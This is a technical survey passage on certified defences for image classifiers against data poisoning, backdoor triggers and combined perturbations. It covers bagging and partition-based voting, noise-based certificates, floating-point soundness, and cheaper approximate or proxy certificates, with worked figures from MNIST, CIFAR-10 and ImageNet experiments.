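Let m be the share of bags that contain an altered example. In the worst case, every model trained on such a bag switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up. The winning class then loses m of the vote and the runner-up gains m, so the prediction stands if p_A − p_B > 2m, where p_A and p_B are the two classes' vote shares before the attack. With 60,000 training examples, bags of 100 and a vote of 90% to 10%, m has to stay below 40%. This certifies the prediction against 305 replaced examples, or 0.51% of the training set.

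Jia and colleagues proved that this simple count is also the Neyman–Pearson bound. The bound changes if the attacker can only delete or only insert examples:

| Attack | Condition for a certificate | Examples certified at 90% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^k) < p_A − p_B | 305 |
| Insert | (1 + r/n)^k − 1 < p_A − p_B | 353 |
| Delete | 1 − (1 − r/n)^k < p_A − p_B | 957 |

Deletion does the least damage because it creates no new bags. The winner can lose the votes of every bag that contained a deleted example, but the runner-up gains none, so the prediction is still guaranteed when almost 80% of the bags are affected. After an insertion, every bag with a new example may vote for the runner-up, and the guarantee holds only until such bags make up 44% of the total. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, an attacker who could combine all three kinds of change did no more damage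 than one who could only replace examples.

The deletion certificate is the one that covers insertions the attacker has already made, as with edges added to a graph. If the vote on the received data is 90% to 10%, the attacker could have added up to 957 of the 60,000 examples without changing the label.

With bags of 100, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 414 replacements, because beyond that number more than half of the bags contain a replaced example. The vote therefore doesn't have to be estimated very precisely. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and divided the allowed failure probability among all 10,000 test images, so that the certificates all hold simultaneously with 99.9% confidence. Even with that correction, 1,000 unanimous votes certify 393 replacements.

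Smaller bags raise the limit but give each model less training data. With bags of 100 MNIST digits, certified accuracy was 91.1% against 100 arbitrary changes to the training set. On the easier task of telling 1s from 7s, bags of 50 gave 96.95% against 50 changes. Under the same attack, two other certificates, one based on private training and one on random flips of every pixel and label, certified nothing.

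### One model for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give each training example to exactly one model. They choose the model with a hash function, which turns the example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of models. The result depends only on the example, so adding or removing other examples never moves it to a different model.

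An inserted or deleted example changes one part of the data and therefore at most one vote. If that vote switches from the winner to the runner-up, the lead falls by two, so the certificate covers a number of changes equal to half the lead, apart from a small correction for ties. If 1,200 models vote 1,000 to 100, the lead is 900, and the prediction is safe against about 450 insertions or deletions. A replacement counts as two changes, because the old example may have belonged to one model and the new one may go to another, so the same vote covers about 225 replacements. The certificate holds even if an attacker works out which model a new example will reach, because it already assumes the most damaging choice.

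These are the results of Levine and Feizi. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%:

| Data set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
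| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |

The method works far better on MNIST because a network can learn something useful from 20 or 50 digits, whereas even 1,000 CIFAR-10 images are too few to train an accurate model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this limit applies to every defence. It conjectures that if accurate prediction requires n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. Partitioning would then be optimal up to a constant factor, provided the models use the most data-efficient learning algorithm available. The main way to improve the certificates would be to learn better from few examples.

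If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. Levine and Feizi first learn image features without labels, then train a small classifier on those features for each share of the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such classifiers reached 89.0% accuracy and certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for the least-squares method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Levine and Feizi's method also gives no guarantee against altered images, which could change the shared features; the least-squares method has no such guarantee either.

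### Exact and estimated votes

The partition certificate holds with certainty because the program counts every model's vote. Bagging estimates the vote from a sample of bags, so its certificates have the usual small chance of error.

Certainty requires reproducible training, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed. The same examples then always produce the same model. They also corrected an existing training script that rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set, because one altered image could then affect every model. Bagging must also keep the models separate, but its training can be random.

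Random bags have an advantage over partitions when an attacker can replace examples. With subsets of 50 MNIST digits and a vote of 90% to 10%, bagging certifies 609 replacements and partitioning about 240. Several replaced examples often fall in the same random bag, where together they damage only one vote. Under partitioning, an attacker can put each replaced example in a different model's training set, and each replacement may affect two models.

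### Getting more from the same votes

Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each example to train several models. For instance, instead of training 50 models on separate fiftieths of the data, it can divide the data into 100 pieces and train 100 models on two pieces each. Each model still sees a fiftieth of the data, and an added example still reaches 2% of the models, which is now two models instead of one. But the attacker can no longer choose those models independently. If one of the two models that share a piece already votes for the runner-up, the added example can help the attacker only through the other. Training takes twice as much computation in this example.

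*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) gets a larger lead from the same models by holding a second vote between the top two classes. Suppose 100 models cast 45 votes for "cat", 35 for "dog" and 20 for other classes. The lead of ten votes certifies about five changes. In the second round, each of the 20 other models votes for whichever of cat and dog it scored higher. If 15 of them vote for cat, the result is 60 to 40, and the attacker needs about ten changes to reverse it.

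The attacker could also try to change which classes reach the second round. To eliminate cat, the attacker would need both dog and fish to overtake it, which takes 17 changes here. Alternatively, the attacker could help fish overtake dog and then beat cat, but the first step alone takes 12. The certificate uses the route that needs the fewest changes. Rezaei and colleagues report that the second round raised the certified accuracy of Finite Aggregation by up to 4.8 percentage points on MNIST and 4.7 on CIFAR-10. In some cases, adding it to plain partitioning beat Finite Aggregation with about a thirty-second of the training compute.

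All these certificates allow the attacker to choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test input, but an attacker who wants to change many predictions has to do it with a single poisoned data set. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) solve an integer optimization problem to calculate how many predictions such an attacker can change at once. They also replace bagging's random draws with a hash-based rule that limits how many bags any one example can appear in.

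### Adding a trigger

Every model that votes receives the test input, so training on subsets can't keep a backdoor trigger away from the models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that partition defences still protect against backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. Removing this assumption requires adding noise to the test input as well.

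*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines bagging with the random flips used for discrete data. The program draws a bag, replaces random feature values and labels in it, and replaces random feature values in the test input. The attacker has changed s entries in each poisoned example, counting the label as an entry, and t entries in the test input. If a bag contains c poisoned examples, the clean and attacked versions of the bag and test input together differ in cs + t entries, and the usual calculation for flips applies to that number. The certificate combines these calculations for every possible c, weighted by how often bags with c poisoned examples occur. For example, if the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the training set, 61% of the bags of 100 contain no poisoned example, and for those bags the flips only have to cover the trigger in the test input.

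Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests on images and malware, BagFlip did at least as well as earlier methods against attacks without a trigger and better against backdoors. Like other certificates based on flips, its guarantee doesn't help against tiny changes to every pixel. BagFlip also treats the label as another feature with the same number of possible values as the other features, so it can't certify against false labels on images of ten different digits if the pixels are only black or white.

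### A threat model with four limits

Rose and Oprea describe poisoning with four separate limits:

- the number of training examples the attacker may alter;
- how far the features of each altered example may move;
- how far its label may change, which in practice means whether it may change at all;
- how far the test input may move.

Several earlier threat models are special cases of Rose and Oprea's. Bagging's certificate against replacements lets the attacker change features and labels without limit, but not the test input. The certificate of Rosenfeld and colleagues allows changes only to labels. Rose and Oprea calculate which combinations of the four limits a prediction can withstand, rather than a single radius. Their attacker may replace training examples but not insert or delete them.

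The defence draws a random bag of training examples and adds noise to their features and labels, and to the test input. The noise can be Gaussian, Laplace, uniform or discrete, and the label noise can differ in kind from the feature noise. As with any certificate based on f-divergences, the proof needs an upper limit on how far apart the distributions P and Q can be.

Each distribution is a mixture over all possible bags, and there are about 10⁴⁷⁸ ways to draw 100 examples from 60,000. The calculation becomes manageable in three steps:

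1. Pair each bag from the clean training set with the bag drawn from the same positions in the attacked one. The divergence between the mixtures is at most the average divergence between the pairs.
2. Group the pairs by s, the number of altered examples in the bag. With Gaussian noise, a bag with s altered examples has moved by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε√s, where ε is the limit for each example. All the pairs in a group therefore share the same upper limit.
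3. Multiply each group's limit by the probability of drawing such a bag, and add up the results.

For bags of 100, this leaves only 101 terms:

divergence ≤ Σ P(s) · δ(ε√s/σ),

where P(s) is the binomial probability of drawing s altered examples and δ(r) is the divergence between two Gaussian distributions at distance r, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose the attacker has altered 1% of the MNIST training set, or 600 images. With bags of 100 and σ = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

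| ℓ2 change allowed to each altered image | Largest shift in the vote | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 79% |
| 1 | 48% | 96% |
| 2 | 62% | over 99.99% |
| Unlimited | 63% | No certificate |

The shift is the total variation distance, and the vote needed comes from the hockey-stick divergences. The last row is plain bagging, which is calculated on the assumption that a single altered image in a bag can change the vote, and 63% of bags contain one. Noise helps when the changes are small enough for it to hide. A change of 2 is four times σ, so the noise hides almost none of it.

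Covering a trigger of length ε_te changes ε√s in the formula to √(ε²s + ε_te²). Because the trigger appears in every vote, covering it requires a much larger vote. If both the trigger and the changes to training images are limited to 0.5, the vote needed in the first row rises from 79% to about 91.5%.

The average in step 1 may overstate the divergence, because it allows for a learning algorithm that knows which positions the program drew. Real training algorithms don't know this, so the models may be more robust than the certificate indicates. Rose and Oprea show that the average doesn't overstate the divergence for plain bagging in the worst case, where no two examples are identical. They also reproduce BagFlip's certificate exactly, and point out that it too allows for an algorithm that knows the positions.

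### When noise helps and when it hurts

Rose and Oprea's experiments on MNIST match the pattern in the table. When the attacker could move each altered image by an ℓ2 distance of 1, bagging with Gaussian noise withstood many more altered images than plain bagging. At a distance of 2, this advantage almost disappeared. Plain bagging was always more accurate without an attack, because noise makes the images harder to learn from.

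The best noise shapes were similar to those for test-time attacks. Gaussian noise worked best against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. Uniform noise was competitive only against ℓ1 changes to less than 1.2% of the training set. Laplace noise was slightly better than Gaussian noise against ℓ1 changes to about 1.5% or more of the training set.

Bagging gives much higher certified accuracy against backdoors than adding noise to the whole training set, as RAB does. Rose and Oprea tested both on MNIST-17, which contains only the digits 1 and 7, and allowed an ℓ2 change of 1 to each altered training image and to the test image. RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once the attacker had altered 0.5% of the training set, while the bagging-based method's was still over 45% with 2% altered.

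RAB fails here because it has to cover all the changes at once. Altering 0.5% of the 13,007 images by a distance of 1 each gives a combined change of 8.1. With σ = 1, even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a distance of only about 3.2. If 2% of the images are altered, a bag of 100 contains two of them on average, with a combined change of 1.4.

The 45% is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% here, as on Dogfish. The comparison also favours bagging, because bagging's threat model limits the number of altered examples, while RAB's limits their total change.

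Label noise helped only on the two-class data sets. Heavy noise on images and labels let Rose and Oprea certify some MNIST-17 predictions against attacks on both, with up to 3.5% of the training set altered. On the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 sets, label noise gave no improvement over plain bagging. Rose and Oprea explain that an image with some noise still contains plenty of information, but its label is the model's only source for the correct answer. The MNIST bags in this experiment held 30 images, an average of three per digit, and the noise changed an average of three labels per bag.

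A defender therefore has to choose between smaller bags, which avoid altered examples, and stronger noise, which makes those that remain less harmful. If the attacker can make large changes, the noise needed to hide them ruins the images, so plain bagging is the better choice. There is no general rule for intermediate cases, and Rose and Oprea say they don't understand the trade-off very well.

### The cost of training the voters

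Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each set of MNIST certificates and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 bags held at most 1,000 images. At that maximum size, training on all 1,000 bags processes as many images as 20 ordinary training runs with the same number of passes through the data. If each model trained on the full data set, as in RAB, the 1,000 models would process as many images as 1,000 ordinary runs.

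Partitioning takes much less computation because each example is used to train only one model, so all the models together process the same number of examples as a single model trained on the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi trained 50 CIFAR-10 models in about 75 minutes on one graphics card, and 1,200 MNIST models in between six and seven hours.

For a large model, weak voters are likely to be a more serious problem than total training time. The largest networks in Rose and Oprea's experiments have 20 layers, and these certificates don't show how well a large model would perform if trained on a fiftieth of its usual data. A defender would also have to store dozens or thousands of such models and run all of them for every prediction.

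One way to reduce the computation is to train a single large feature extractor on trusted data and let only the small final classifiers vote. When Jia and colleagues used features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose significantly. The certificate then depends on the pretraining data being clean. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks on pretraining data that still affect the model after fine-tuning on clean examples.

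In 2026, Saxena and colleagues proposed a defence against backdoors that takes less computation. The defender trains one model on each part of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, and adds random noise only to the test input. Each vote comes from a randomly chosen model and a fresh noisy copy of the input. With 250 models and ten inserted examples, the attacker can directly control at most 4% of the votes. If the noise limits the trigger's effect on the remaining votes to 20%, the total shift is at most about 23%, so a vote above about 73% is enough to certify the prediction. The defender trains the 250 models once and can then certify any number of test inputs, though each certificate still requires many predictions.

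Other recent certificates avoid voting. Rose and Oprea cite Sosnin and colleagues (2025), who track the range of effects that poisoned data could have through each step of gradient-based training. This gives a guarantee for one trained model, so the defender doesn't need to train thousands. But proving the guarantee requires analysing the training algorithm, whereas a vote over subsets works with any algorithm.

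## What happens when the attack is not the one assumed

In the running example, Gaussian pixel noise with σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.16. Attackers don't have to stay within that radius, so a defender has to compare the changes an attacker can make with those the certificate covers.

A certificate still holds against a different attack if every change the attacker can make lies inside the certified region. For example, if the absolute changes to an image add up to at most 1, their Euclidean length is also at most 1, so a certificate with Euclidean radius 1 covers them.

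If only some of the attacker's options fall inside the certified region, the proof covers only those. Suppose the attacker may recolour one pixel. Turning it from pure red to black changes one colour value by 1, which is within the radius, so the label can't change. Turning it from pure red to green changes two values by 1 each, a total distance of 1.41, which is outside the radius. The smoothed classifier may well give the same label after either change, but the certificate guarantees this only for the change to black.

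If the attack acts on something the defender never randomized, the proof gives no guarantee. Corrupted training data is the clearest example, because it changes the base classifier, which the proof treats as fixed.

### Either attack, or both at once

Anderson and colleagues list separate smoothing schemes for ℓ1, ℓ0 and Wasserstein attacks (the last measured by how far pixel brightness has to move across the image). A defender may face a union of these threats, where the attacker uses one of them, or a combination, where the attacker uses more than one on the same image.

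A smoothed classifier is certified against the union of two attacks if it has a certificate for each. A classifier smoothed with uniform noise and one smoothed with Gaussian noise are different functions and may return different labels for the same input, so an ℓ1 certificate for one and an ℓ2 certificate for the other don't protect either classifier against both attacks.

One smoothing distribution has to cover both the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, which weakens the guarantee. With σ = 1 and a 79% vote on an ImageNet picture, uniform noise certifies an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 but an ℓ2 radius of only 0.003, because an ℓ2 attacker can shift the cube of noise along all 150,528 axes at once. Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.81 for both. On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0 with uniform noise, and Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 with Gaussian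 noise. Covering both norms therefore lowered certified accuracy by about 12 percentage points, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) builds on the same two guarantees, which use Gaussian noise for ℓ2 and uniform noise for ℓ1. *UniCR* (2022) presents a framework for approximating certificates for any ℓp attack and any continuous noise. The framework could help a defender find the radius that one kind of noise gives in each of several norms, but an approximate radius is a guarantee only if it can't exceed the true radius.

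An attack that combines two kinds of change needs a different proof. A brightness certificate covers brighter and darker versions of the received image, and a pixel certificate covers small pixel changes to that image. If an attacker brightens the image and then changes its pixels, neither certificate covers the result, because the pixel changes were made to the brightened image rather than the received one.

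The defender can add both kinds of noise to every copy. If the pixel noise has standard deviation σ and the random brightness change has standard deviation τ, a pixel change δ combined with a brightness change b leaves the label unchanged when

√( (‖δ‖₂/σ)² + (b/τ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This assumes that colour values may go outside the range 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, τ = 0.4 and a 90% vote, the formula certifies a pixel change of 0.6 or a brightness change of 0.48, each on its own. If the attacker makes both changes, the vote could fall to 34%. Certifying the combination requires a vote of 95.5%. A defender could instead apply the two bounds one after the other, starting the second from the worst vote the first allows, but that would require 99.2%.

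The extra noise also makes the images harder to classify, by an amount that depends on the transformations. In Li and colleagues' TSS experiments on ImageNet, allowing brightness changes of up to 20% on top of rotations within ±30° lowered certified accuracy only from 30.4% to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for blur, translation, brightness and contrast together was 58.2%, lower than for any of these changes alone, even though Li and colleagues had cut each limit to a quarter or less of the one used for that change alone.

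### Poisoned training data and smaller radii

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) tested whether corrupted training data could shrink the certified radii of an entire class. The attacker made faint changes to training images of that class and left the labels correct. No pixel value could change by more than 0.1 on MNIST or 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

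The team optimized these changes against three training methods designed for smoothing. One trains on noisy images, MACER also maximizes the certified radius directly, and SmoothAdv trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. They then trained new models from scratch on the poisoned data and certified 500 clean test images of the target class, the digit 8 or ships. These are the average certified radii at σ = 0.25, with misclassified images counted as zero:

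| Training method | Data set | Clean training data | Poisoned training data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | MNIST | 0.896 | 0.325 | 64% |
| Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10 | 0.521 | 0.059 | 89% |
| MACER | MNIST | 0.915 | 0.431 | 53% |
| MACER | CIFAR-10 | 0.593 | 0.379 | 36% |
| SmoothAdv | MNIST | 0.896 | 0.672 | 25% |
| SmoothAdv | CIFAR-10 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 46% |

The reduction ranged from 25% to 89% across all 15 combinations of method, data set and noise level, and exceeded the paper's headline figure of 30% in 11 of them. Poison made for one training method also worked against the others.

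Training on noisy images failed against an attack that took the noise into account, but it resisted one designed for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the attack designed for ordinary training lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but lowered a noise-trained network's accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues still holds here because it takes the base classifier as given. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.521 corresponds to a vote of 98% and a radius of 0.059 to a vote of 59%. Poisoning lowered the votes, and the formula correctly returned smaller radii. The poisoned classifier was in fact easier to fool, as the average ℓ2 change needed on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.75 to 0.13. The theorem guarantees that the label is stable within the computed radius, but not that the radius will be as large as it would have been after clean training.

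A defender with trusted images of every class could notice the damage, because those images would have unusually small certified radii. Certificates against poisoning don't cover an attack this large. If the attacker used the full allowance on all 5,000 CIFAR-10 ship images, the combined ℓ2 change would be about 118, far above the 3.2 that can be certified using training noise with σ = 1 and 10,000 models.

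### When the program departs from the proof

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier for which rounding causes the usual procedure to issue false certificates.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a pixel value is 0 in the clean image and 0.5 in the attacked one. Adding noise of 0.0234 to the clean value gives 0.0234. Getting 0.0234 from 0.5 requires noise of −0.4766, but the computer can store only −0.476 or −0.477, so the result is 0.024 or 0.023. A base classifier could use the extra digit to identify the noisy copy as coming from the clean image, whereas in exact arithmetic it could have come from either image. A trained network is unlikely to depend on such digits, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier.

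The paper proposes a sound procedure and compares its certificates with the old ones. For ordinary image files, the program can make rounding harmless by rounding the noise to whole steps of 1/255 before adding it. The image already lies on this grid, so the result is the same as adding exact Gaussian noise and rounding afterwards. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the usual radius holds for any attacked image on the grid. The program still has to draw each step with the right probability. The split points of Levine and Feizi avoid this problem because they need no sampling.

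The base classifier must also be a fixed function. The same paper describes a program that returns class 0 for its first million calls and class 1 afterwards. Class 0 would get every vote during certification, but the program would return class 1 later. A more realistic mistake is leaving a network in training mode, where some common layers make its output for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

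### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certified label can still be wrong, so an attacked image can have a certificate just as a clean one can. Their example is a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the vote for every input, so all its answers are certified but useless.

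They also argue that certificates can help attackers, because a radius shows where no successful attack exists and so narrows the search. They therefore recommend showing radii only to trusted users. Users may also have trouble interpreting a radius, since an ℓ2 radius of 2 could contain many other clean images in one data set and none in another. They worry most that the word "guarantee" will lead organizations to neglect other protections, which they call "security theater".

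The paper's own theorem shows that an ℓ2 certificate fully covers ℓ1 attacks of the same size, so its claim that an attacker can negate any ℓp certificate by switching to another norm is partly too strong. The claim holds up better in the reverse direction, since an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.07.

Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that even an incomplete improvement helps security. They accept that this may be true, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. A better reply is that a limited claim can be both true and useful if its limit is stated, as it is with certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, so no ℓ2 attack below that size could reduce accuracy on the test set below about 49%. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which images an attacker has altered. Certified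 accuracy also shows how poor the classifier that always gives the same answer is, since it would score only 10% on a balanced ten-class test.

The concern about helping attackers matters mainly when the model is secret, because anyone with a copy can compute the radii. But that doesn't help a customer who sees the word "certified" without the threat model, the radius and the share of inputs covered. Cullen and colleagues also recommend shared, audited software, following the example of OpenDP, a differential privacy project. Differential privacy software had rounding errors too, and researchers found attacks that exploited them.

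### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Two proposals from 2026 address the cost of certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces the 100,000 network runs with a calculation:

1. Run the network once and measure how its internal features respond to small changes in the input.
2. Extrapolate from this to estimate how noise would spread the scores of the classes, treating the spread as Gaussian.
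3. Convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often each class comes first, and put a lower confidence bound on the winner's share into the usual formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8. With a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the time fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

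The paper claims to preserve the formal guarantee, but its confidence bound accounts only for the random draws in step 4, not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real votes. A theorem limits the KL divergence between the distributions in steps 2 and 3 when the spread of the scores is small, but the limit contains an unspecified constant, and the proof chooses the Dirichlet parameters differently from the algorithm. The algorithm doesn't subtract any approximation error from the vote. Even a known divergence of 0.02 would allow an error of up to 10 percentage points, and subtracting that from a 99% vote at σ = 0.5 would cut the radius from 1.16 to 0.61. The extrapolation in step 2 would need a separate allowance. It assumes small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28.

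The paper's own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct voting at σ = 0.5 gave the correct class a certified majority on 8.4% of images, while the approximation did so on 85.4%. At radius 1.0, the figures were 0% and 75.2%. Both methods are supposed to estimate votes under the same noise, and sampling error is small with 100,000 real votes. The most likely explanation is that the approximation describes how the network behaves near the clean image rather than how it votes on noisy copies. The approximation is fast, but its radii are only estimates and can't be treated as certificates until someone bounds the error.

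### A guarantee on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes proxy certificates, which openly replace the guarantee for each input with one that holds on average. The full certificate is needed only to set up a cheap test:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled clean images from the same source as future inputs, and run the full certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to every image that fails, and record the network's score for its label.
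3. Set a threshold high enough that failing images rarely exceed it.
4. For a new image, take the majority label over 50 noisy copies. Run the network on one more noisy copy, and approve the label if its score exceeds the threshold.

A false approval occurs when the test approves a label that an attack has changed. The method keeps the average rate of false approvals at or below a chosen level (5% in the experiments) for every attack within the stated radius.

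To allow for the attack, the threshold has to be stricter on clean images. For Gaussian noise, the 5% becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), where r is the attack size. At σ = 0.5, that is 2.7% for an attack of 0.14, 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. The calculation also adds one imaginary failure to the calibration set, so a limit of 0.08% needs at least 1,200 calibration images. The experiments used 200 to 500, so the basic method can't approve anything at an attack size of 0.75. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image approved 38.9% of images at that size with a vision transformer, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

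These are the results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and attacks of up to 0.14:

| Procedure | Images approved | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Full certificate | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy first, full certificate if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The last row exceeds the first only because it includes 2.3% of images that the proxy approved but the full certificate did not. At an attack size of 0.5, the proxy alone approved 29.0% of images, while the full certificate approved 54.7%.

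Deterministic methods also need only one run, and they give a guarantee for each image. The paper quotes a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 0.14 for LipNeXt, a 2026 network built to limit how fast its output can change. The proxy reached 48.5% and the full smoothing certificate 56.1%.

The 5% limit is on false approvals as a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 56% of images, the guarantee allows up to 9% of those approvals to be false. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate with an unlucky set can exceed it. One measured rate was 5.8%. Rare classes and unusual images can have much higher rates.

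The clean images must come from the same source as the calibration set, and the attacker must not choose which images to submit or know the random noise in advance. Because each submission gets fresh noise, an attacker who can resubmit an attacked image has more than one chance. If the image passes the test 3% of the time, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 46%.

The procedures therefore support different statements about a single input:

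| Procedure | Guarantee for one input | Permitted error | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled smoothing | Majority label is stable within R | Usually 0.1% for each input | Fixed base classifier, correctly sampled noise |
| Exact vote over all settings | Majority label is stable within R | None | Fixed base classifier, attacked values on the grid |
| Proxy certificate | None | Chosen average rate, such as 5% of inputs | Clean inputs from the calibration source, fresh secret noise |
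| Laplace-bridged smoothing | None without an error bound | Unknown | Approximation close to the real votes |

The proxy paper suggests using its method to audit large data sets, monitor robustness and decide which inputs need the full certificate. In those uses, an operator can tolerate a known rate of mistakes.
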